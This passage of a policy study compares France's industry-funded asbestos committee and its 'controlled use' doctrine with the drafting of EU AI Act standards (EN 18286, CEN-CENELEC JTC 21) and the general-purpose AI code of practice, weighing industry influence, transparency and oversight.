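The committee included producers, the INRS, the national consumer institute, several doctors and epidemiologists, and officials from the ministries of labour, health, industry and the environment. All the main union confederations took part except Force ouvrière. The committee had no legal status or official mandate. It met 98 times in thirteen years, including working group meetings, in the offices of a public relations firm that the producers paid. Marcel Valtat, who headed the firm, was the committee's secretary general. The INRS was also asked for money, mostly for travel to conferences, and in 1986 the Force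 ouvrière delegate on the INRS board opposed a grant for another trip to Montreal.

France already had an official body, the Conseil supérieur de la prévention des risques professionnels, where the labour ministry presented draft safety rules to unions and employers. The epidemiologist Marcel Goldberg told the senators that, as far as he knew, this council had never taken up the subject of asbestos to warn the authorities. Regular discussion of asbestos took place in the informal committee instead.

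### Controlled use

The committee defended a doctrine called controlled use, under which firms may keep working with a dangerous substance if they limit exposure to it. The 1977 decree already followed this approach. It capped the dust in workplace air at an average of 2 fibres per millilitre over an eight-hour day. It required employers to use wet processes or enclosed machines, measure dust levels every month, and give exposed workers a yearly medical examination.

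Jean-Luc Pasquier, who ran the labour ministry office responsible for dangerous products, gave the senators two general reasons for the doctrine. A substitute may have its own dangers that take decades to appear, and inspectors tend to lose interest in a substance once the law forbids it. He added that regulators treat most workplace carcinogens this way. His reasons make sense for a substance that firms can contain, but asbestos dust escaped control in several ways.

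The limit did not protect workers against cancer. In April 1977 Jean Bignon, a lung specialist, wrote to the prime minister that standards of this kind protected workers against scarring of the lungs but surely not against cancer. Speakers at the Montreal symposium presented evidence for this in 1982, the year the committee began work.

An eight-hour average also hides short bursts of heavy dust. If a worker spends two hours in air with 8 fibres per millilitre and six hours in clean air, the average is

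(2 × 8 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 2

and the employer has complied. The Jussieu researchers made this objection in 1977, with the example of a machine that ran for two hours a day and polluted a whole workshop.

Many of the people at risk never worked in an asbestos factory. A ministry review found that in 1979 only the firms that processed raw asbestos seemed to have understood and applied the decree. The ministry had listed about 200 firms that used asbestos, but knew little about garages, building sites or demolition. Patrick Brochard, a doctor on the committee, said exposure in shipyards had reached 100 to 1,000 times the limit. By 2005, building workers accounted for 80 per cent of observed mesotheliomas.

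Controlled use also seemed more reasonable to people who believed that nothing could replace asbestos. Brochard said that the producers and the industry ministry had told the committee's doctors the same thing. Yet the INRS had recommended substitutes in 1967 and again in 1972. French use fell from about 35,000 tonnes in 1996 to 200 tonnes in 1997, the first year of the ban, and 12 tonnes in 1999. Such a fast drop suggests that industry could have replaced most asbestos well before the ban.

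### How the committee's advice reached the government

In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a ban on asbestos. The committee's scientific working group replied that the agency's authors were not well known and that their study contained no new data, and it advised attacking the study as pseudo-scientific. The committee then decided to send its critique to four French ministers, the American ambassador and, through the French embassy in Washington, the agency itself. Officials from the four ministries sat on the committee and, according to the minutes, were responsible for making sure that the file went through the official procedure. A private committee's critique could therefore reach Washington looking like the view of the French state.

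Valtat wrote to the prime minister and seven other ministers in 1989 to promote controlled use. In 1991 a committee delegation met Claude Imauven, then an official at the industry ministry. By 2005 he was a senior executive at Saint-Gobain, a building materials group that had made asbestos products, and he defended the company's record before the senators. The clearest sign of influence came in September 1992, when the government, answering a written question from a member of parliament, presented the committee's work as an example and said the policy of controlled use did not need to change.

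Former officials deny that the committee made policy. Martine Aubry, who was director of labour relations at the ministry from 1984 to 1987 and later became labour minister, said that the committee had no role in drafting rules and that the ministry took part in 200 to 400 working groups. Pasquier said that its purpose was to write leaflets on the dangers of asbestos and how to avoid them. Aubry and Pasquier may well be right that the committee did not draft the rules. France lowered its exposure limits in 1987 and 1992 to comply with European directives, and Dériot and Godefroy accept that the committee influenced policy less directly than by writing the texts.

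The committee's larger effect was probably to make a ban seem unnecessary. The ministries were poorly placed to form their own view, because the labour ministry had one tiny office for such hazards and the health ministry had nobody working on asbestos. The officials who would have had to threaten the industry with a ban relied on the committee for much of their information.

### Why the unions took part

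Jobs were the main reason. Serge Dufour of the CGT, one of the largest union confederations, said that in 1977 an employer in Paray-le-Monial, a town in Burgundy, agreed that the fibre was toxic and let the staff representatives choose between continuing to use it and closing the factory. Other unions and doctors recalled disputes about extra pay for dangerous work, which compensated workers for the risk without reducing it. The restraint that Mancur Olson expected of broad groups did not appear, probably because workers would have lost their jobs at once, whereas the illness came decades later.

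The 1977 decree also reduced the pressure for a ban. According to Henri Pézerat, a toxicologist who helped lead the Jussieu campaign, unions that had questioned the use of asbestos later asked only for enforcement of the decree, which left the university scientists isolated.

The committee probably also attracted unions as a source of information. Dériot and Godefroy note that unions had less information and fewer means of investigation than employers. At the committee, unions could hear specialists and follow the international research. But it did not give them an independent source of expertise, because the producers had told the specialists that no substitutes existed.

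Force ouvrière stayed out of the committee from the start. Its representative, Jean Paoli, told the senators that the committee's worst offence was its claim that asbestos could be used in a controlled way. The other confederations left only at the last meeting, on 25 September 1995, when the ministries also announced that they would no longer attend.

### The ban and the death toll

By then asbestos was back in the news. Widows of several teachers at a vocational school in Gérardmer filed a criminal complaint in 1994. In March 1995 the British epidemiologist Julian Peto published a study in *The Lancet* showing that mesothelioma in Britain was occurring far beyond asbestos factories, notably among building workers.

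On 2 July 1996 the national medical research institute, INSERM, presented a review of nearly 1,200 publications. It concluded that every type of asbestos causes cancer and that regular exposure could be dangerous even at low doses, and it forecast many deaths. Jacques Barrot, the labour minister, announced the ban the next day, with a few temporary exemptions that ended in 2002. Most of the evidence was years old, and Dériot and Godefroy ask why it had not been enough to act on before.

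The senators attributed 35,000 deaths between 1965 and 1995 to asbestos and expected another 60,000 to 100,000 over the following 20 to 25 years. The committee cannot be blamed for all of these deaths, because mesothelioma typically develops 30 to 40 years after exposure. Someone who inhaled fibres between 1982 and 1996 would typically develop it between 2012 and 2036. Most of the expected deaths would therefore result from exposure before the committee existed, and many deaths from exposure in the committee's own period would fall late in the forecast or after it.

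In four rulings in March 2004, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held the state liable to asbestos victims. It found the state at fault for having no specific rules on asbestos before 1977 and for adopting late and inadequate rules afterwards. The government had argued that the science was uncertain. The court's legal adviser replied that the risk of death was established and that the state should have checked whether its rules worked.

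### Earlier bans in corporatist countries

Most other countries where unions and employers help make safety policy acted earlier than France, which suggests that joint rule-making itself did not cause the delay. The dates below are for chrysotile, or white asbestos, the main type still on sale in France in the 1990s. They come from the senators' list and the chronology in *A Worn-Out Welcome*, a call for a worldwide ban. The two lists sometimes disagree, perhaps because many early bans had exceptions.

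| Country | Ban on chrysotile |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 1980 or 1986 |
| Norway | 1984 |
| Sweden | In stages from 1986 |
| Austria | 1990 or 1994 |
| Netherlands | In stages from 1991 |
| Finland | 1993 or 1994 |
| Germany | 1993 or 1994 |
| France | 1997 |
| Belgium | 1997 or 1998 |
| United Kingdom | 1999 |

All five democracies that Schmitter counted as broadly corporatist acted before France. Britain, which he did not include, acted later. The United States, the usual example of pluralism, adopted a ban in 1989, but producers defeated it in court two years later.

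Sweden is the most useful comparison, because its unions were also involved but had their own experts. The national occupational safety board banned crocidolite, or blue asbestos, in 1973 according to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*, but in 1982 according to the French senators. In 1975 Anders Englund, medical adviser to the union confederation LO, submitted a study based on the national cancer register. It found clusters of mesothelioma among building workers and former employees of a locomotive factory. Wide newspaper coverage of the study added to the pressure on the authorities to review their rules.

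French unions had no comparable evidence. France did not begin systematic monitoring of mesothelioma until 1998, and the doctors on the committee worked with a secretariat that the producers paid. In Sweden, the union confederation's own adviser took public data to a public authority, and newspapers then pressured that authority.

This comparison supports, but does not prove, the view that the committee's design mattered more than joint rule-making itself. Denmark's early ban fits this view, but its date alone does not show what part the country's tripartite bodies played. The strength of the industry could also explain much of the pattern. Belgium, home of the multinational Eternit, banned asbestos about as late as France. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* describes how producers delayed action in Germany and at European level through ordinary lobbying. The French industry might have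 won some delay without the committee, but the committee gave its position the apparent support of unions, doctors and ministries.

### What former members say, and what the courts decided

Several former members still defended the committee in 2005. Moyen said it hurt him deeply to hear people say he had made life easier for the producers. Daniel Bouige, another participant, argued that the committee filled a gap, since no public agency could handle such a complex problem. The health minister of the time credited it with practical leaflets on sprayed asbestos in buildings. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was milder than the Senate's. The Assemblée report called the gaps in enforcement obvious but held that controlled use was not abnormal for its time.

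Philippe Huré of the INRS said the producers gradually took over the discussions. He dated the change to the late 1980s, when the committee turned to asbestos sprayed in existing buildings. By his account, members felt they were doing something useful while companies went on selling asbestos cement.

In June 1995 Brochard and Bignon praised the committee's thirteen years of work in a letter to the housing minister, but ten years later Brochard told the senators that the committee should never have existed and that the producers had misled its doctors. Dériot and Godefroy doubted that anyone could be manipulated for years without sharing at least some of the committee's aims.

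Criminal cases against people linked to the committee have failed. An investigating judge charged Aubry and seven people involved in the committee with involuntary manslaughter and injury. The Paris appeal court cancelled all eight charges in 2014, and the Cour de cassation, the highest court for criminal matters, upheld the decision (*Martine Aubry mise hors de cause par la Cour de cassation*, Le Quotidien du Médecin). Prosecutors later asked judges to close about twenty asbestos cases because medical experts could not establish when each victim had been poisoned, and therefore who was responsible at the time.

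Victims then tried to bypass the investigating judges. In November 2021 nearly 2,000 people summoned 14 former officials, executives and doctors directly before a Paris court over their links with the committee. The court annulled the summons because the document did not link each defendant's actions to particular victims, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La justice refuse la tenue d’un procès pénal réclamé par des victimes*. The victims' association said it would file again. The case against the managers of Eternit, France's largest producer of asbestos cement, ended for good on 3 September 2024, when the Cour de cassation refused to hear the last appeals, according to the same newspaper's *Non-lieu définitif dans le dossier Eternit* (2024). No criminal court is known to have tried anyone for their role in the committee.

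### Applying the five questions and the entrenchment test

The committee imposed no obligations, so the rules to judge are those of the 1977 decree, which it defended. The decree was specific, setting a numerical limit and requiring monthly measurements. It formally covered every workplace where staff inhaled asbestos dust, but in practice it reached the factories and missed most of the building trade, whose workers made up most of the later victims.

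Outside checks were weak. Employers arranged the air measurements and paid the company doctors. When an earlier parliamentary inquiry asked for labour inspectors' reports on one Saint-Gobain plant from 1975 to 1995, the ministry could not find any. Penalties came too late to change behaviour. From 2002 the courts almost always found employers at fault when sick workers sued, but a fund to which all employers contribute pays most of the compensation. The senators expected the total to be between €27 billion and €37 billion over twenty years, and warned that spreading the cost this way gave individual firms little reason to prevent disease.

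The fifth question is whether the rules were hard to undo quietly. They were, because the government could not have repealed the decree unnoticed. The decree's limits also became stricter over time. But a committee that most citizens had never heard of could help keep a ban off the agenda, and it left no formal decision that a court or parliament could review.

The committee also fails the entrenchment test. Producers had seats and paid for the secretariat, while people already ill had no representatives, and no national victims' association existed until 1996. The senators mention no makers of substitute materials among the members either. The committee had no statutes, and so no admission rules that gave outsiders a right to join. The arrangement mainly favoured asbestos over competing materials such as cellulose and synthetic fibres. Asbestos stayed cheap partly because its price did not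 include the cost of the illness it caused, which workers and the social insurance system paid.

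## Technical standards for the EU AI Act

The committee that drafts Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI works at the European Commission's formal request, whereas the French asbestos committee had no legal mandate and wrote no rules of its own. The AI committee's standards have legal effect because authorities presume that a firm following a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal complies with the AI Act. Companies have a strong presence on the committee, as asbestos producers did on the French one, but the Commission reviews each standard and can refuse it.

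### From Article 17 to EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building, testing and monitoring its products. The article lists 13 subjects the system must cover, including data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and tests before, during and after development. The Act does not specify how thorough a test must be or what record would satisfy an inspector.

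The standard EN 18286:2026 is meant to supply that detail. It went through five steps:

| Step | Who decides | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group | Working Group 2 of the joint committee |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Vote and adoption | National standards bodies | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
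| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The working group and the enquiry date come from the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2025). The tracking service Digital Policy Alert recorded the adoption in *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) and the citation in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

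CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, with five working groups. Experts join through a national body, but in a working group they speak for themselves and their employers, and the group settles the text by consensus. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by Davenport, who convened Working Group 3, suggests that these groups can be short of experts. In slides on the group's draft standard for bias, he marked the part on how to measure bias "help welcomed" and urged his audience to ask their national bodies for a nomination.

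The national bodies hold the votes. Each has a "mirror committee" of its own members, which agrees on a position that its delegation must follow in JTC 21. When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country may then comment, including people who belong to no standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts another 17 organisations that can comment as partners or liaisons of JTC 21. The ordinary procedure ends with a formal vote.

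The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. For earlier laws it often hired consultants to assess drafts, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff. Its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes the checklist these officials apply. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the firm's competence or resources. This last criterion fits awkwardly with Article 17, which places a duty on the firm.

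CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a set of requirements and guidance for defining, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Suppose the Act obliges a company that sells software for sorting job applications to test its product at several stages. A standard could add requirements for a written test plan, a named person who approves it and a dated record of every result. An inspector could then check whether the record exists.

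But the inspector could not tell from the record whether the software treats applicants fairly. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, accepts that standards bodies tend to focus on process and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a company can complete every required step for finding and reducing bias and the harm may still be there.

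### The dispute over an international standard

Hallensleben and Shrishak spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, and several described a long fight over quality management.

Large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, according to one expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard became JTC 21's editor for quality management. Adopting it would have saved drafting time, and firms that already used it would have had little to change.

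The problem with ISO/IEC 42001 was that it treats "risk" as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a firm could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits and opportunities. If unfairly rejected applicants rarely complained, for instance, the firm might have counted unfair rejection as a minor risk.

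JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own text, going through the international standard line by line and keeping what fitted. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. The definitions in the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), reflect the compromise, with one group of terms for management systems and another for the AI Act. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

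The Commission could do this because it had its own experts, which the French ministries lacked on asbestos. It has registered seven officials as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards at once and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

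International texts still shape much of JTC 21's work. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards the committee was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Of the seven international standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. A Huawei vice-president chaired the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and the European consumer and union organisations have no automatic right to join it. Companies that take part in both committees can therefore settle much of a text before it reaches JTC 21.

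### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who the others are or whom they work for. In late 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who described themselves as members or whom colleagues described that way. It found 143:

| Background | People | Share |
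|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. Consultants do not have to declare who pays them.

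The sample omits at least 57 experts, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 39 per cent, with none of the missing experts coming from business, and about 68 per cent, with all of them doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants selling advice on the AI Act have an obvious motive to mention it. The organisation also had a view of the matter before it started counting, although several insiders told it that the list looked accurate.

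The European Commission (2025) broadly agreed with the count. In January of that year, it told Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry and called this "a functional feature of standards". It added that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety standards.

A year later, the Commission gave a different answer in its reply to the Ombudsman, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not state how many experts had responded.

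The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. A self-employed consultant could reasonably choose the label "independent". If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had done so, only the 54 company employees would have counted as industry, and 62 per cent of the sample would have fallen into the other categories. Whether a consultant should be counted as business depends on the client, and neither count can show who the clients were.

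National delegations may also matter more than headcounts, because they hold the votes. The few national bodies that publish membership lists have a similar makeup to the sample or are more commercial. In France, more than half the members of AFNOR's AI committee come from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. At the British body, which still takes part despite Brexit, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 were from industry.

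A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, which a small firm cannot do. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft officers regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the agreed national position, but they help form it, and an official on one national committee said no more than five people there actually wrote standards.

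### What unions, consumers and small firms can do

EU law gives four organisations a recognised place in standardisation. The ETUC speaks for workers, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. They can attend meetings, comment on drafts, propose wording and lead groups, but they have no vote.

They use these rights unevenly. ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, which drafted the standard. A convenor chairs the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus, so this position may give more influence than a vote. ECOS mostly follows the work. The ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, whose newsletter gives outsiders some idea of what the committee is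 doing.

Limited funding restricts what ANEC and the ETUC can do. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, from AI to machinery. The Commission estimates that EU funding covers most of their costs, but accepts that long procedures and a lack of specialised skills still hold them back. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC said that collecting everyone's comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents.

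The Commission relies on CEN and CENELEC to deliver the text of the standards, so the process would stall if they left. In that sense they are what Streeck and Schmitter called a private interest government. Drafting would continue without the ETUC, which places unions between pluralism and corporatism. They have more access than a lobbyist, but far less weight than they had in the Danish pension talks, where no agreement was possible without them.

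### The case for letting industry draft

The strongest argument for industry's role is that writing the standards requires its knowledge. The people who build and test AI systems know which measurements are feasible and which would only generate paperwork. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and standards they cannot follow would protect nobody. The Commission makes both points and adds that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, if applied to JTC 21, would bar AI providers and so exclude the people who understand the technology.

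Industry interests also differ. A hospital supplier that buys AI components and a company that tests products for others both gain from strict standards. This fits Mancur Olson's point that broad groups bear more of the harm they cause. The sample included representatives of medical device makers and DEKRA, a testing company. Giorgi, too, sees some advantage in leaving technical details out of the law, because including them would make it even more complex.

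But some of JTC 21's decisions are not technical. Providers must reduce risks to an acceptable level, and how much unequal treatment is acceptable is a question about rights, which engineers have no special competence to answer. European standards have long covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, but the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a proposal from the European consumer organisation BEUC, would bar standards bodies from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. Giorgi likewise objects to handing those decisions to private organisations.

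The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports both sides of the debate about industry's role in setting standards. Industry brought a finished text, so the committee did not have to write every clause itself, but the text's definition of risk would have undermined the duty under the Act. The companies' expertise was useful because the Commission and other participants could identify the text's flaws.

### The Ombudsman's decision

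In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was failing to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents made public, consultants' clients disclosed, and a better balance of interests. These demands resemble the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

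The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of the law only once the Official Journal cites it. It argued that drafts and minutes produce no legal effects, and that publishing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also did not know the experts' employers, because the platform it can access shows only the national body that appointed each one.

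CEN and CENELEC said they had tried to be more open than usual, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still don't allow working documents to be shared outside the organisations.

Anjinho was not satisfied at first. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

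Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later. According to the summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to include more civil society groups. She encouraged the Commission to use its powers to push the bodies towards more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions on how.

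The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. It also came too late to affect EN 18286, the first standard, which went through its enquiry stage, adoption and citation while her investigation was under way.

### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 explains part of the delay, and the defects the Commission found in February 2025 probably added to it. The Commission urged the two bodies to act. According to the ETUC newsletter, JTC 21 received a new calendar at a plenary in Copenhagen in late 2025, with strict time limits on experts' work on comments. The limits may speed up the drafts, but they could also make it harder for an organisation with one expert to defend its comments against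 a company with a team.

Partly because the standards were late, the EU then postponed the deadlines for firms. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties would have taken effect. It delayed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

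Firms, especially small ones, had a fair complaint about having to meet vague duties without the standards they had been promised. But the postponement gives committee members who oppose the duties an incentive to stall. If slow drafting delays the law, a company can gain time by raising objections. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately delaying the European work to keep the process at the international level. They offered no proof, and ordinary disagreement among volunteers could cause the same delay.

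The postponement also helps firms that already have a product on sale more than it helps newcomers. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The delay gives existing firms more time to bring systems under this exemption, while a newcomer that launches in 2028 must comply from the start.

### Common specifications

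Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce a standard that does not adequately protect fundamental rights. Firms that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would by following a harmonised standard, while firms that do not must show that their own solutions are at least as good. The Commission withdraws the specifications once a suitable harmonised standard is available.

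This is a version of the threat of legislation, but the chance that the state acts (p in the earlier arithmetic) has been low for common specifications. In February 2026, after both deadlines had passed, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It said it would consider guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

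The Commission has been more willing to refuse a standard than to write one. This may be reasonable, since a few officials can judge a text, but writing one requires enough specialists to cover risk management, data, cybersecurity and other subjects. However, a refusal alone does not hurry anyone if the deadline for firms moves whenever standards are late.

### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also set up an Advisory Forum, whose membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small firms with others. The Commission appoints members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia for two-year terms. The three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, have permanent seats, as do the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

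The Forum first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, represents the non-commercial side. Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial side. Neither is from one of the companies that dominate the discussion of JTC 21.

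The Forum can only give opinions and recommendations. The Commission must consult it on standardisation requests and common specifications, but the Forum cannot amend a standard or block a citation, and it has no right to see JTC 21's drafts. The AI Office proposed AI companions and AI agents as options for the Forum's first work. The Forum first met less than a month before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, too late to affect the text. It is more balanced than the national bodies that vote on the standards, where industry often has the majority.

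### Judging EN 18286

The standard makes the duty in Article 17 more specific, but mostly on procedure. An inspector can check whether a firm has the required processes and records. The Act's other requirements cover how well the product must perform, and standards for those were still in preparation in October 2026.

The duty binds every provider that sells a high-risk system in the EU, whether or not the provider belongs to a standards body. Employers and hospitals that use these systems have separate, lighter duties.

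Outside checks are weak because the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and authorities look only afterwards, if at all. Some products, such as many medical devices, need an independent assessor under their own laws. Providers of certain biometric systems also need one, unless they apply the cited standards in full, in which case they may assess themselves.

A provider without a proper quality management system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. But these fines cannot apply to this duty before December 2027. Because they punish rule-breaking, a firm that follows every clause and still harms people has a strong defence.

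The rules would be hard to undo quietly but easier to soften. A revised standard would have no legal effect until the Commission cited it, and the Commission publishes every citation. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard. But the committee that would write the revision meets in private, and a changed definition in a long technical text is easy to miss.

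On the entrenchment test, the procedure favours established firms more clearly than the text does. Large companies can pay fees in several countries and send several experts, and they know the international standards that much of the work draws on. Consumer groups and unions depend on EU grants, and people an AI system might harm have no seat unless a recognised organisation represents them.

The text is harder to judge because nobody has yet had to comply with it. A quality management system is largely a fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms. The Act reduces this burden by requiring the system to be proportionate to the provider's size, and it allowed the smallest firms to meet some parts in a simplified way. Small Business Standards' leadership of the working group may also have helped small firms. Clear standards can be worth more to a small company than to a large one, which can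 pay lawyers to interpret the Act. But large companies that already run systems based on ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer changes to make.

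## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The European Commission gave companies a large part in AI rule-making well before the AI Act. In June 2018 it appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethical guidelines. Around two fifths of the members came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch. The European Trade Union Confederation had one seat.

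The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described the group's work in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He counted four ethicists among its members, including himself. He and a researcher from the online retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the chairman, a former president of Nokia, gently asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives, and members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

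Metzinger called the outcome ethics washing, although he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time. His is only one member's account, and the guidelines were not binding. But in 2024 the Parliament and the Council banned social scoring in the AI Act, so elected politicians wrote into law a limit that the expert group had been unwilling to call non-negotiable. They did not ban autonomous weapons, because the Act does not apply to military AI.

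### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Unlike the 2019 guidelines, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes how providers can meet legal duties. The Act requires providers to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

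The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting. It put 13 experts in charge of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical precautions, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical precautions, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The experts who drafted the safety chapter describe themselves, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Company employees often write the drafts in standards committees, but they did not draft the code.

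The Commission had received nearly 430 submissions by the first draft, and nearly 1,000 people took part overall (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Participants had two weeks in November 2024 to comment on the first draft. A second draft followed in December and a third in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments until 30 March. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's target date, without publishing another draft in the four months after the third.

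Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Act allows for this difference in treatment. Its article on codes of practice lets the AI Office invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other groups "may support the process". The same article contained a threat of legislation, since the Commission could impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

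### Corporatism without associations

The Commission chose 13 experts and delegated the drafting to them, as a corporatist government would. In most other ways the process was closer to an open consultation. The experts served as individuals and did not represent any organization's members. Unions could take part like anyone else, but they had no reserved place. The AI developers' trade associations cannot commit their members, so each company decided for itself whether to sign the code.

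No single participant, including any one company, could have stalled the drafting. It continued after Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out in 2025. But the code would have achieved little if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused to sign it, so the largest developers had bargaining power even though they had no vote.

The arrangement became more corporatist after the code was published. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories now have a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help ensure the code is applied coherently. Civil society groups sit on the Advisory Forum, which cannot decide how the code applies.

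### Fundamental rights in the list of systemic risks

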